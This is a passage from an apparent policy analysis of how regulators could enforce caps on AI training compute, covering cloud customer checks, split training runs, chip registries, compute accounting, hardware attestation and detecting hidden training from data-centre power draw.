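| The workload itself | Code, training data, settings | No, for reasons of privacy |

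The enforcer would need the information in the last row for an exact count. Without it, the provider doesn't know the number of active parameters or training tokens. It also can't tell whether a job started from fresh weights or continued an earlier run, or whether text generated on its chips was used to train another model. Under a cumulative cap, any of these facts could decide whether the developer had broken the law.

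Customers' descriptions of their work supply some of the missing information, but Egan and Heim concede that a provider would struggle to verify them. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that, as this technology develops, it will let customers prove specific facts about a workload without revealing the rest. For now, a provider can't check details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

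### Which customers the actual rules cover

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud providers, based partly on a 2021 executive order about foreign cyberattacks. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report to the government when one of them trained a large model that could help with such attacks. Neither duty covered American customers, though providers would have had to ask enough questions to establish who was foreign. Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed it to require the training reports. Heim and colleagues had recommended also covering domestic customers at the frontier.

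California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster whenever a customer, American or foreign, used enough compute to train a covered model. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep access logs, keep its other compliance records for seven years, and give those other records to the Attorney General on request. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

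These duties would have helped enforce a cap, but they had large gaps. The bill set the same minimum cluster speed as Executive Order 14110, so a provider with 50,000 of the example chips would have had no duties. No information would have reached the state automatically, so the Attorney General would have needed to know which operator to ask. The maximum penalty for an operator's first violation was $50,000, a tiny fraction of what the operator would earn from hosting a run at the threshold.

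The newest rule covers remote access to chips abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export. A company that could not legally import a chip could therefore rent it in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, and it requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

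"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Each example chip scores 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres networked to work as one count together towards the threshold. The measure treats 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic alike, which avoids one of the ambiguities in Executive Order 14110.

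| | Commerce proposal (2024) | SB 1047 (2024) | BIS rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not final when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 | Vetoed | In force |
| Customers covered | Foreign | All | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in listed countries |
| Does it cover an American-owned developer? | No | Yes | No |
| Scale at which duties begin | Any foreign customer for identity checks; large models for reports | Clusters of about 100,000 example chips | About 750 example chips |

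The BIS rule covers only foreign customers, so it does not enforce a domestic cap. An American developer could rent 100,000 chips in Texas, exceed 10^26 FLOP in a month and never appear in a report under it. The rule does show that the government is willing to make data centres trace their customers' owners and add up capacity across sites, even at a scale far below what a cap of 10^26 FLOP would require. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach that cap. Extending these checks to domestic customers would need new legal authority, but providers would already have staff who knew how to carry them out.

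### How a large run can look like several small ones

Even if providers had to report every large customer, each would report only what it had supplied. A developer could therefore avoid being reported by dividing a training run into parts that each fall below the reporting threshold. This is called structuring, a term from banking, where customers broke up large transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file above $10,000.

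Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP, and providers must report any customer that uses more than 5 × 10^25. A developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four providers:

| | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider's record | 10,000 | 87 | 20.9 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| The four records pooled | 40,000 | 87 | 83.5 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |

None of the four providers has anything to report. If they pooled their records, the enforcer would see the combined total, the matching dates and, if the identity checks were good enough, a common owner. Network records might also show regular exchanges of data between the four sites. This evidence would justify asking for the training logs, but it would not prove a breach, because a company may lawfully train four separate models with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each.

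A lower reporting threshold would make it harder to divide a run this way. If providers had to report from 10^25 FLOP, a run above the cap would need at least 11 unreported parts. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, so at least one would host two or more parts and could notice that they were connected. However, each provider would need to host only one part, and many more companies can supply 10,000 chips for a month than can supply a whole frontier run.

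Pooling also raises a legal problem. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other, and they ask the government to publish guidance. A simpler solution is for each provider to report to the enforcer, which would do the matching. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' legal names with identifiers to protect privacy. Each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, so someone would first have to work out which companies have the same owner.

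### A method for detecting split runs

Seferis and Fist propose a two-stage method. In the first stage, the provider checks each workload against thresholds for total operations, speed and the bandwidth between machines. It labels the workload "training" if it exceeds all three thresholds or the customer says it is training, and "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the operations threshold at 10^24, so that the provider would still record a part one hundredth the size of a forbidden run.

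In the second stage, a program searches all of one customer's records. It adds up the compute used by workloads that ran one after another, since each could have continued training from the weights of the last. It also adds up the compute used by workloads that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data, and then tries combinations of both. If a combined total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within about three years, the program flags the customer for inspection.

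Seferis and Fist argued that the method would detect each form of structuring, but they did not test it on real or simulated records. Splitting a run over time doesn't change its total compute. A developer can disguise training by adding other activity, but that doesn't reduce the compute the training needs. Sites that train one model together normally have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself. The one exception they identified is training in which the parts work almost independently, for instance if a developer trained the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and combined them at the end.

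The argument about time is convincing as long as all the records name the right customer. If a developer rents through companies with no visible connection, the program will search each company's records separately and find nothing. As Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, the method also depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips.

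False alarms could be common. The program would flag a company that trained two unrelated models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP one after the other. The speed test is even stricter. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP per second, and because the method uses theoretical speeds, roughly 1,100 of the example chips would be enough to trigger it. Renting that many costs about $19 million a year. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect that very few companies can afford frontier training, but many more could afford to rent 1,100 chips. The results would be more useful for choosing whom to audit than as evidence against anyone.

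### Training across distant sites

The threat from structuring depends partly on how well a model can be trained at several sites at once. Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips because they exchange updates after every step. Newer methods, such as DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes.

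Seferis and Fist relied on small experiments, which trained models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each and cut communication by a factor of about 500. There is now stronger evidence from Covenant-72B, a model that Rahman (2026) describes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Its developers compressed its updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that such methods make it much more feasible to split a training run between providers, but expresses uncertainty about how likely anyone is to try.

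For an enforcer, less frequent exchanges and compression mainly make network traffic a weaker clue. Their savings multiply, so if sites exchange updates a hundredth as often and each update is 150 times smaller, traffic falls by a factor of 15,000. A detector set to notice a thousandth of normal training traffic would miss this, and setting it much lower would flag more customers who were only moving data between clouds. These methods would not change the pooled chip-hours, so as they improve, the enforcer would have to rely more on knowing who owns each account.

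Splitting a run wastes some computation because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman's simulator estimates the loss at about 20% for one run on two sites and 40% for another on seven. Both runs involve models smaller than the example model, and the loss should be smaller for larger models. If the developer in the four-provider example lost 20%, it would need 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to do the work of 1.2 × 10^26, which would put the pooled total even further above the cap.

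Rahman mainly studied a more extreme case, in which a developer avoids cloud providers altogether and spreads its own chips over many small sites. Each site has computing power equal to at most 16 H100s, the registration threshold in Scher's proposal, and an ordinary internet connection. The developer has up to two years. The simulator gives these results:

| Target, after losses from distance | Cost of hardware | Ordinary run that would produce an equally good model |
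|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column is lower for large runs because small sites have little memory, so the developer must train a model that is too small for the amount of compute. Rahman concludes that developers could evade all three thresholds. But judging by the figures, evading a cap of 10^26 FLOP would gain a developer little. It would spend $3.8 billion on a model that anyone could lawfully match with about a fifth of the permitted compute.

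A cap of 10^24 FLOP is much more vulnerable to evasion. For $6.3 million, the simulated developer could match an ordinary run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit. These figures are projections from smaller experiments, and Rahman thinks most of them underestimate how well distributed training works, so evasion could cost less. To make evasion harder, Rahman recommends registering clusters by total memory as well as speed, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

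### Privacy and cost

Some critics think KYC for cloud customers conflicts with privacy law. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites this objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Egan and Heim reply that the scheme would use information the provider already has, such as chip-hours and how the chips are networked, and would not require access to code or data.

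That answer works well for usage records but less well for identity checks. Egan and Heim's suggested list includes the home addresses, birth dates and government identity numbers of a customer's owners and key staff. They note that customers already have this information ready for their banks, but more copies mean more chances of a leak. An enforcer could reduce the risk by leaving personal details with the provider and collecting only company names, ownership links and chip-hours.

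Whenever the usage records were ambiguous, someone would have to look at the work itself, which would bring back the privacy problem. Egan and Heim expect an industry backlash if that happens, and compare it to the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016. An enforcer could avoid making providers spy on their customers by demanding the logs directly from the developer, with a court order if necessary.

The cost objection also comes from banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect a much smaller burden for compute providers because so few customers would be above the threshold. Their argument is persuasive for a threshold at the level of GPT-4, where a customer would be spending about $29 million on the example chips. But if the cap were low enough to require monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, as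 Scher proposes, providers would be investigating customers who had spent about $14,000.

Customers who disliked the checks could also switch providers. Heim and colleagues think the scheme will succeed only if many countries adopt it, since otherwise AI work may move to places with less oversight. If an American developer rented computing power abroad, the enforcer would probably no longer receive the provider's report. The developer could also buy its own chips instead of renting.

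### Developers that own their data centres

Several of the largest developers already train on their own chips, so no outside provider can report on them. Google and Meta do, and xAI trained Grok-3 and Grok 4 in a data centre it built in Memphis. Those two models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are the three mentioned earlier with estimates above 10^26 FLOP. About 86% of their combined estimated compute came from a data centre run by the developer. Three models are a very small sample, and the estimate for Claude is speculative, but cloud providers' reports would clearly miss some of the runs that a cap would most need to catch.

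Renting compute does not guarantee an independent report of its use either. Heim and colleagues point to the close partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. These providers have also invested in their customers, so they stand to gain if the customers' next models succeed and would have a reason to overlook an unusual bill. But a provider that filed a false report would be taking a legal risk, and its invoices would pass through accountants and other staff who might not want to share that risk.

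Both proposals try to cover companies that supply their own compute. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology firms could monitor and record their internal use as a cloud provider would. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its use as internal. The law could require the manager of a company's data centres to file a report separately from its research division. Separate reports would catch some honest mistakes, and more people would have to cooperate to report a false total.

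But the two reports would still come from one company, whose executives could tell both divisions what to write. If the reports agreed, the enforcer would know only that the company was consistent. An independent check would have to start with the companies that made and sold the chips.

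## Reconciling chip inventories with declared work

Every check described so far starts with a run that somebody has reported or billed for. To be reasonably sure that a developer trained nothing else, an enforcer needs compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods for this. The enforcer registers the chips, establishes how much they can compute, makes the owner log every workload, checks a sample of the log, and investigates any capacity the log doesn't account for.

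### Registering the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of chip owners. Tracking would begin at the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Each company that cuts, packages or sells the chips would be responsible for them until it handed them on. The directory would link each chip's serial number to its final owner, who would have to report any sale or loss. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that they were at the locations listed in the directory.

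A single country can't supervise foreign factories, but it can require importers and sellers to report chips' serial numbers. Ansari rates registries as a near-term option and physical inspection as possible now.

The directory needs to be quite accurate. About 31,800 of the example chips can reach 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, and 7,900 can do it in a year. For an owner of 500,000 chips, that is 6.4% and 1.6% of the fleet. If that owner falsely reported 2% of its chips as scrapped, it would have enough for a year-long run. Shavit would investigate any owner that lost many chips at once, but an enforcer should probably also ask for proof of destruction when losses are small and steady.

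### The quarterly accounts

Suppose a developer owns 500,000 of the example chips. In a 91-day quarter they provide 1,092 million chip-hours, or about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, which is only 6.4% of the total. The developer's accounts might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
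| Serving customers | 500 | 45.8% |
| Declared training runs | 300 | 27.5% |
| Research experiments | 170 | 15.6% |
| Idle, broken or under repair | 80 | 7.3% |
| Unexplained | 42 | 3.8% |
| Total | 1,092 | 100% |

The unexplained hours are too few for the forbidden run in 16-bit arithmetic but enough for it in 8-bit arithmetic, where it would need only 35 million.

The developer could also hide work by overstating the other entries. To rule out a 16-bit run, the enforcer needs the unexplained hours and any overstatement to total less than 69 million. Since 42 million hours are already unexplained, the overstatement must be less than 27 million hours, or 2.6% of those entries.

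The margin shrinks if the fleet grows or the developer takes longer over the run:

| Fleet | Length of the forbidden run | Share of each quarter's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips | One quarter | 6.4% |
| 500,000 chips | Two quarters | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 chips | One quarter | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 chips | Two quarters | 1.6% |

An unexplained share of 3.8% would be small enough only in the top row. Combining two quarters doesn't help, because the unexplained hours add up too. After six months, the smaller fleet would have 84 million unexplained hours, more than the run needs. Owning more chips doesn't make the records proportionally more accurate, but a developer that doubles its fleet has to halve its percentage error to offer the same assurance.

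The pattern of the unexplained hours may be more informative than their total. Broken chips leave short gaps across the whole fleet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 500,000 chips would suffer about 240 interruptions a day. A hidden run would more likely leave gaps on the same connected machines week after week, and the enforcer could investigate those first. Training methods that need less communication weaken this clue, since the developer could spread the run more thinly across the fleet.

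### Turning declared work into chip-hours

To fill in the accounts, the enforcer has to know how many chip-hours the declared work needed. This is difficult because utilisation, according to Baker and colleagues, can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. Suppose the developer says its customer service, training and research ran at 40% utilisation when they actually ran at 43%. The work would have taken 68 million fewer hours than the log shows, which is nearly enough for the forbidden run even before the developer uses any of the unexplained hours.

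Baker and colleagues suggest crediting the developer only with the hours an efficient operator would have needed. That closes the loophole but penalises honest developers with slower code. If the enforcer assumed 43% and the developer honestly achieved 40%, the same 68 million hours would appear to be missing. Baker and colleagues would base the assumption on what operators achieve in practice and offer technical help to those who fall short. Testing the developer's own code on a few of its chips, as suggested earlier, would give a fairer figure.

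Power meters can help show which machines were idle, but they are a poor way to count operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Even under their most favourable assumptions, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of a chip's peak capacity. If the same percentage applied to the example fleet, the hidden work could reach 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the cap.

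The enforcer could instead check whether each machine's electrical pattern matches a declared workload. But a mismatch shows only that the work is undeclared, not that it is AI. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the alarm on a monitor of this kind was on 99.8% of the time when chips ran undeclared non-AI work.

### Fixing the log before the sample

The developer must not be able to edit the log once it knows which entries the inspectors will check. It could therefore send the enforcer a hash of each entry as soon as it records that entry. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. The enforcer can't read the entry from the hash, but it can later demand the original and confirm that nobody has altered it.

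Cankaya and colleagues want to do this for all data entering and leaving a data centre. Optical splitters would copy the traffic to a device that hashes it, and another splitter would let the developer confirm that the enforcer receives only hashes. So far they have a design and a software simulation. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

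The device is mainly meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building, but a developer could still hide data in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. A developer who trains past a cap has broken the law even if the weights never leave, so for enforcing a cap, the hashes would be more useful as a tamper-resistant log.

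Sampling takes little effort. If a forbidden run took up 6.4% of the chip-hours under a false description, a random sample of 46 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. At 1.6%, the sample would need about 190 chip-hours for the same chance. Recognising that a sampled entry is false is harder.

### Ways to check a sampled workload

Inspectors can repeat part of the work, or ask the chips (or a guard processor attached to them) for a signed record. They can also inspect the network to see whether those chips could have taken part in a large run at all. The last column follows Ansari's ratings:

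| Method | What it can establish | What the enforcer must trust | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running part of the work | The recorded data and code lead to the recorded result | A secure test machine, and tests that catch forged records | Extra compute and storage | Needs research |
| Signed reports from current chips | A chip's identity and firmware | The manufacturer's keys and firmware | Small, as the features exist | Near-term |
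| Guard processors (FlexHEGs) | How much compute a set of chips used on a model | The processor, its enclosure and their makers | New hardware, with an unknown effect on speed | Needs research |
| Limits on network links | A group of chips can't easily join a large run | Switches, cables and regular inspections | Less flexible use of the chips | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |

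### Re-running part of the work

Shavit proposes that developers keep a full "training transcript" containing saved copies of the weights (checkpoints), the data in the order used, and the code and settings. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one onto a trusted machine, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later one. Small random differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the inspector has to allow some error.

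*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less compute and that inspectors can apply to every part of the transcript. A language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this effect fades as training continues. The inspector takes a few passages that the developer says it used between two checkpoints and checks that the effect rises sharply for them at the later one. If it doesn't, the developer probably invented the checkpoint or skipped some of the data. In experiments with GPT-2 and other small models, verification took as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. At that rate, an enforcer would need about 6,500 chips to check everything a fleet of 500,000 chips did.

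A developer might also forge a transcript that leads to the right final weights, for instance by choosing convenient starting weights or ordering the data to steer the model towards those final weights. Choi and colleagues block this by making the developer commit in advance to a random seed that determines both the starting weights and the data order. This leaves a serious gap for reinforcement learning, because the model generates rollouts as it trains and nobody can fix their order beforehand. Choi and colleagues also describe their tests as heuristic, so a new kind of forgery might pass all of them.

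A successful re-run supports the developer's account of what it trained, but the developer may still have exaggerated the chip-hours to hide another run. It could do this by falsely claiming the recomputation described earlier, which raises the count from six operations per weight per token to eight. If the developer claimed full recomputation for all its declared training but did none, a quarter of the claimed operations never happened. In the example accounts, that would free 75 million chip-hours, enough for the forbidden run.

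Baker and colleagues list other kinds of padding, such as declaring the same job several times or submitting code full of calculations the chips never performed. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues think padded code would be harder to catch.

To check the hours a developer says its chips spent serving customers, inspectors could rerun a random sample of requests and compare the new answers with the originals. The developer would have to record the random seeds and which requests it processed together, because both can change a model's output.

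### What the chips can sign for

Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature and can then issue a signed report of its identity and firmware. These reports would help keep a registry accurate, but they don't provide the signed count of operations needed to enforce a cap.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that the protected mode behind these reports did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. A year later, Ansari still treated the lack of multi-chip support as the main limitation, relying on the same paper. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that firmware able to attest to a chip's activity did not yet exist. The law has created little demand for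 such firmware, since neither Executive Order 14110 nor SB 53 required records from the chips themselves.

Shavit's proposal depends on firmware of this kind. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of it. Inspectors would later select some chips and ask the developer for a training transcript that explains each hash. They need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, so they can inspect very few. For a run lasting a year, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections reduces to:

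n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qr)

Here n is the number of chips inspected over the year, p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the fleet that took part, and r is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one copy in the period inspected. Shavit assumes that the developer uses its chips at full capacity, so q is only 0.63% for a run of 10^26 FLOP on the example fleet. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and inspectors look back over 30 days, r is 95%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need to check about 380 of the 500,000 chips. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 a year.

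That is little work, but it catches only runs that reach about twice the cap, because copies saved before a run crosses the cap are not evidence of a breach. To catch smaller breaches, the enforcer would have to use a lower figure in the formula and inspect more chips.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything connected to it, and a tamper-proof enclosure would hold both the chip and the processor. The processor could monitor all the data and instructions passing in and out. Processors on different chips could then combine their records into a signed statement that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above the cap on a particular set of chips. This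 is very close to what an enforcer wants to know, although it covers only those chips.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in current chips for domestic regulation in the meantime, but only where operators cooperate, which a developer hiding a forbidden run would not do.

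### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart also suggest dividing some data centres into groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips in a group would have fast links to each other, but the group's outside connection would carry little more than the text going to and from customers. One group alone would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code, and the enforcer could then worry much less about what those chips were doing.

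How well this works depends on the speed of the outside connection. If 62 groups trained the example model of 4 × 10^11 parameters together for a year, they would have to exchange updates of about 800 gigabytes each time. Ansari describes a proposed limit of one gigabyte per second, at which each exchange would take 13 minutes and ordinary training would be impractically slow. But with the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, an exchange would take under six seconds, so the limit would have to be much tighter.

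Text needs far less capacity. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, a group would send out about one megabyte per second. At that speed, even a compressed exchange of training updates would take an hour and a half. By comparison, the sites in INTELLECT-1, a distributed run cited by Ansari, exchanged updates every 38 minutes. A limit that tight would therefore badly slow a patient developer but might not stop it.

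Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for link limits. Generating rollouts looks just like serving customers, since a group of chips mostly sends out text and only occasionally needs new weights. If rollouts use most of a run's compute, groups with restricted links could supply that compute.

### Unregistered, older and exempt chips

The accounts cover only the chips in the registry. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some that governments might not be able to find. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that such chips will stay in use for years with limited guarantees or none. An A100 is about a third as fast as the example chip, so around 95,000 A100s could reach the cap in a quarter, or around 24,000 in a year.

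A government could set a registration deadline, offer an amnesty until then, and use sellers' old invoices to find owners who didn't register. If keeping a large number of unregistered chips were an offence, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what the chips had computed. Older chips that can't sign attestations could still have meters and restricted links.

Exemptions create the same kind of gap. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt from logging, because the same hardware also runs climate models and other non-AI work. If the developer in the example had 5% of its fleet exempted, it would gain 55 million unlogged chip-hours. Together with the 42 million unexplained hours, that is more than enough for a forbidden run.

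### Tampering

A company with physical possession of a chip has plenty of time to attack it. It could install older firmware that doesn't keep logs, or try to extract the signing key. Shavit proposes inspecting randomly chosen chips, ideally in packaging that shows any interference, since most physical attacks leave damage. In a FlexHEG, opening the enclosure would erase the key and could disable the chip permanently. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed updates every few months, which would prevent the owner from running old firmware indefinitely.

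Ansari expects a commercial developer to attack software more than silicon, and defences against software attacks already exist in some form. But Google designs its own AI chips, so it could also write the firmware that counts its own operations. An outside body would then have to review and sign that firmware, and compare a few chips with the published design.

### Accurate records with the wrong label

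A log can correctly record every chip and hour and still misdescribe the work. Shavit gives the example of a developer that reports one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the previous one. Hardware attestation alone wouldn't expose this, because each signed record would be true.

Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that an inspector can reproduce. Developers often have good reasons to continue training an old model, so the rule would need an exception for runs where the developer names the earlier model and adds its compute to the total. A developer could also join records from different runs and present them as a single run. Choi and colleagues test for this by checking whether the model still shows fading traces of the data it supposedly saw earlier.

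The developer might also describe training as a physics simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running part of the simulation between two saved states, examining the code, or moving such work to chips less suited to AI. They would also require any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. That would make it hard to profit openly from a hidden run, but it wouldn't expose a model the developer used only in small-scale research.

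### Trade secrets and customers' data

Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector may see the training data and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit tries to avoid this. The developer would at first hand over only hashes of these files. Later it would load the files themselves onto an isolated cluster that both sides trusted, where the inspector's tests would run, and only the results would leave.

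A domestic regulator has an easier task than a treaty body, because it can bind its inspectors to secrecy by law. But a single cluster holding checkpoints from every leading developer would be an obvious target for thieves. Keeping a sealed machine at each developer's site might be safer, though this would cost more and give the developer more opportunity to tamper with the machine.

Customers' requests are a separate problem because some AI companies offer not to keep them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing, so the objection is mainly about privacy. They suggest letting large customers keep their own records, storing only a random sample that the enforcer chooses from hashes, or deleting everything after a few days. If the developer deletes requests that quickly, the enforcer has to draw its samples just as often and can't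 re-run the work when an employee reports a hidden run months later.

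## Detecting training that was not declared

A developer can leave a training run out of its log or describe it as something else, but the chips still draw power while it runs. Since June 2026, several studies have tested whether an outsider could recognise training from that power draw or from the chips' activity counters. Their detection rates are high, though nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, single chips or small groups of chips. The methods also need a sensor at the site, so an enforcer first has to find any undeclared data centres.

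### Why training shows up in the power draw

Thousands of chips have to exchange results after every training step, so they all work and pause together. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to protect the grid from the resulting power swings, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly at each pause. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the combined swing for 100,000 H100s at about 67 MW, repeating every one to ten seconds.

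Serving customers usually produces a different power pattern from training. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how a chip uses a lot of power while the model reads a prompt, less while it writes the answer, and idles when there are no requests. Users send requests at different times, so the bursts tend to average out across a large site. But *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) found that under a steady full load, requests can start and finish together, which makes power use rise and fall regularly during serving too, though without training's large periodic drops.

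A rhythm in the power draw suggests that someone is training, but it doesn't show how much computation the run has used. The amount matters because a cap allows training below the limit. Total power is also a poor guide to the amount, as the previous section explained.

Meters are therefore most useful on chips that the developer says are used only to serve customers. In the example accounts from the previous section, serving was the largest entry, at 45.8% of chip-hours. A meter could help check that nobody was training on those chips.

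### Metering a whole site

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's electricity use in five-minute windows. One main workload took 90% of the peak AI power. It was training in half the windows and serving in the other half, with a few small training and fine-tuning runs in the background in both cases.

Real training rhythms drift, because one slow or overheated chip delays all the others. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. The study's detector tracks the drift. It cuts each window into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and finds the strongest path through the frames along which the frequency changes slowly. It flags training if the path's average strength exceeds a threshold, which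 Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of windows without a main training run would exceed it.

When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught every run with moderate drift and 96% of runs with the most extreme drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A utility's billing meter, which typically records a total about every 15 minutes, would miss the rhythm.

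The detector searches only for patterns that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and some training runs repeat more slowly than that even when no one is trying to hide them. On the 50,000-chip cluster from earlier sections, a training step on 16 million tokens would take about 1.9 seconds, but a step on 32 million would take 3.8 seconds. An enforcer could widen this range, but the detector would then need longer frames.

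The study also tested eight ways of hiding a run, at 46 settings in all. The detector caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise, a variant tested separately, hid training in 73% of windows. It didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each operation. In a test on a very small model, getting an equally good result took 93% more compute with this disguise and 267% more with a less effective one.

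That overhead would also make the run harder to hide in the accounts. With 93% overhead, work that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would need 134 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, or about 12% of the example fleet's quarterly chip-hours instead of 6.4%. However, the test model had only 30 million parameters, and the overhead could be quite different for a large model.

Operators who smooth their power use for engineering reasons may threaten this method more than those trying to hide training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a real cluster whose engineers were worried by large power swings and wrote software to smooth the chips' power use. The training pulses then disappeared from the cluster's power trace. Grid operators have good reasons to want this smoothing everywhere, since *EasyRider* reports that some new data-centre projects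 were refused because of such swings.

If a battery smooths the power draw, the enforcer can put its meter between the battery and the chips, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest. That doesn't help when software on the chips does the smoothing. However, their detector caught every simulated run in which the operator filled in the power dips, so a faint rhythm may survive. They had no recordings from a real facility to check this.

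*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that when one training job spans several campuses, power use at all of them rises and falls at the same times. Unlike a single meter, grid records could therefore expose a run that a developer had split between sites, at least if the sites exchanged results at every step.

### From five-minute windows to a day

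The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, not to a site or a training run. A day has 288 such windows, so a site that does no forbidden training would set off about three false alarms a day. An enforcer monitoring 100 such sites would get about 288 false alarms a day and would soon start ignoring the alarms.

An unhidden training run would trigger about 276 alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent, a clean site would have ten or more on fewer than one day in 1,000, so counting alarms is easily enough to tell the two cases apart.

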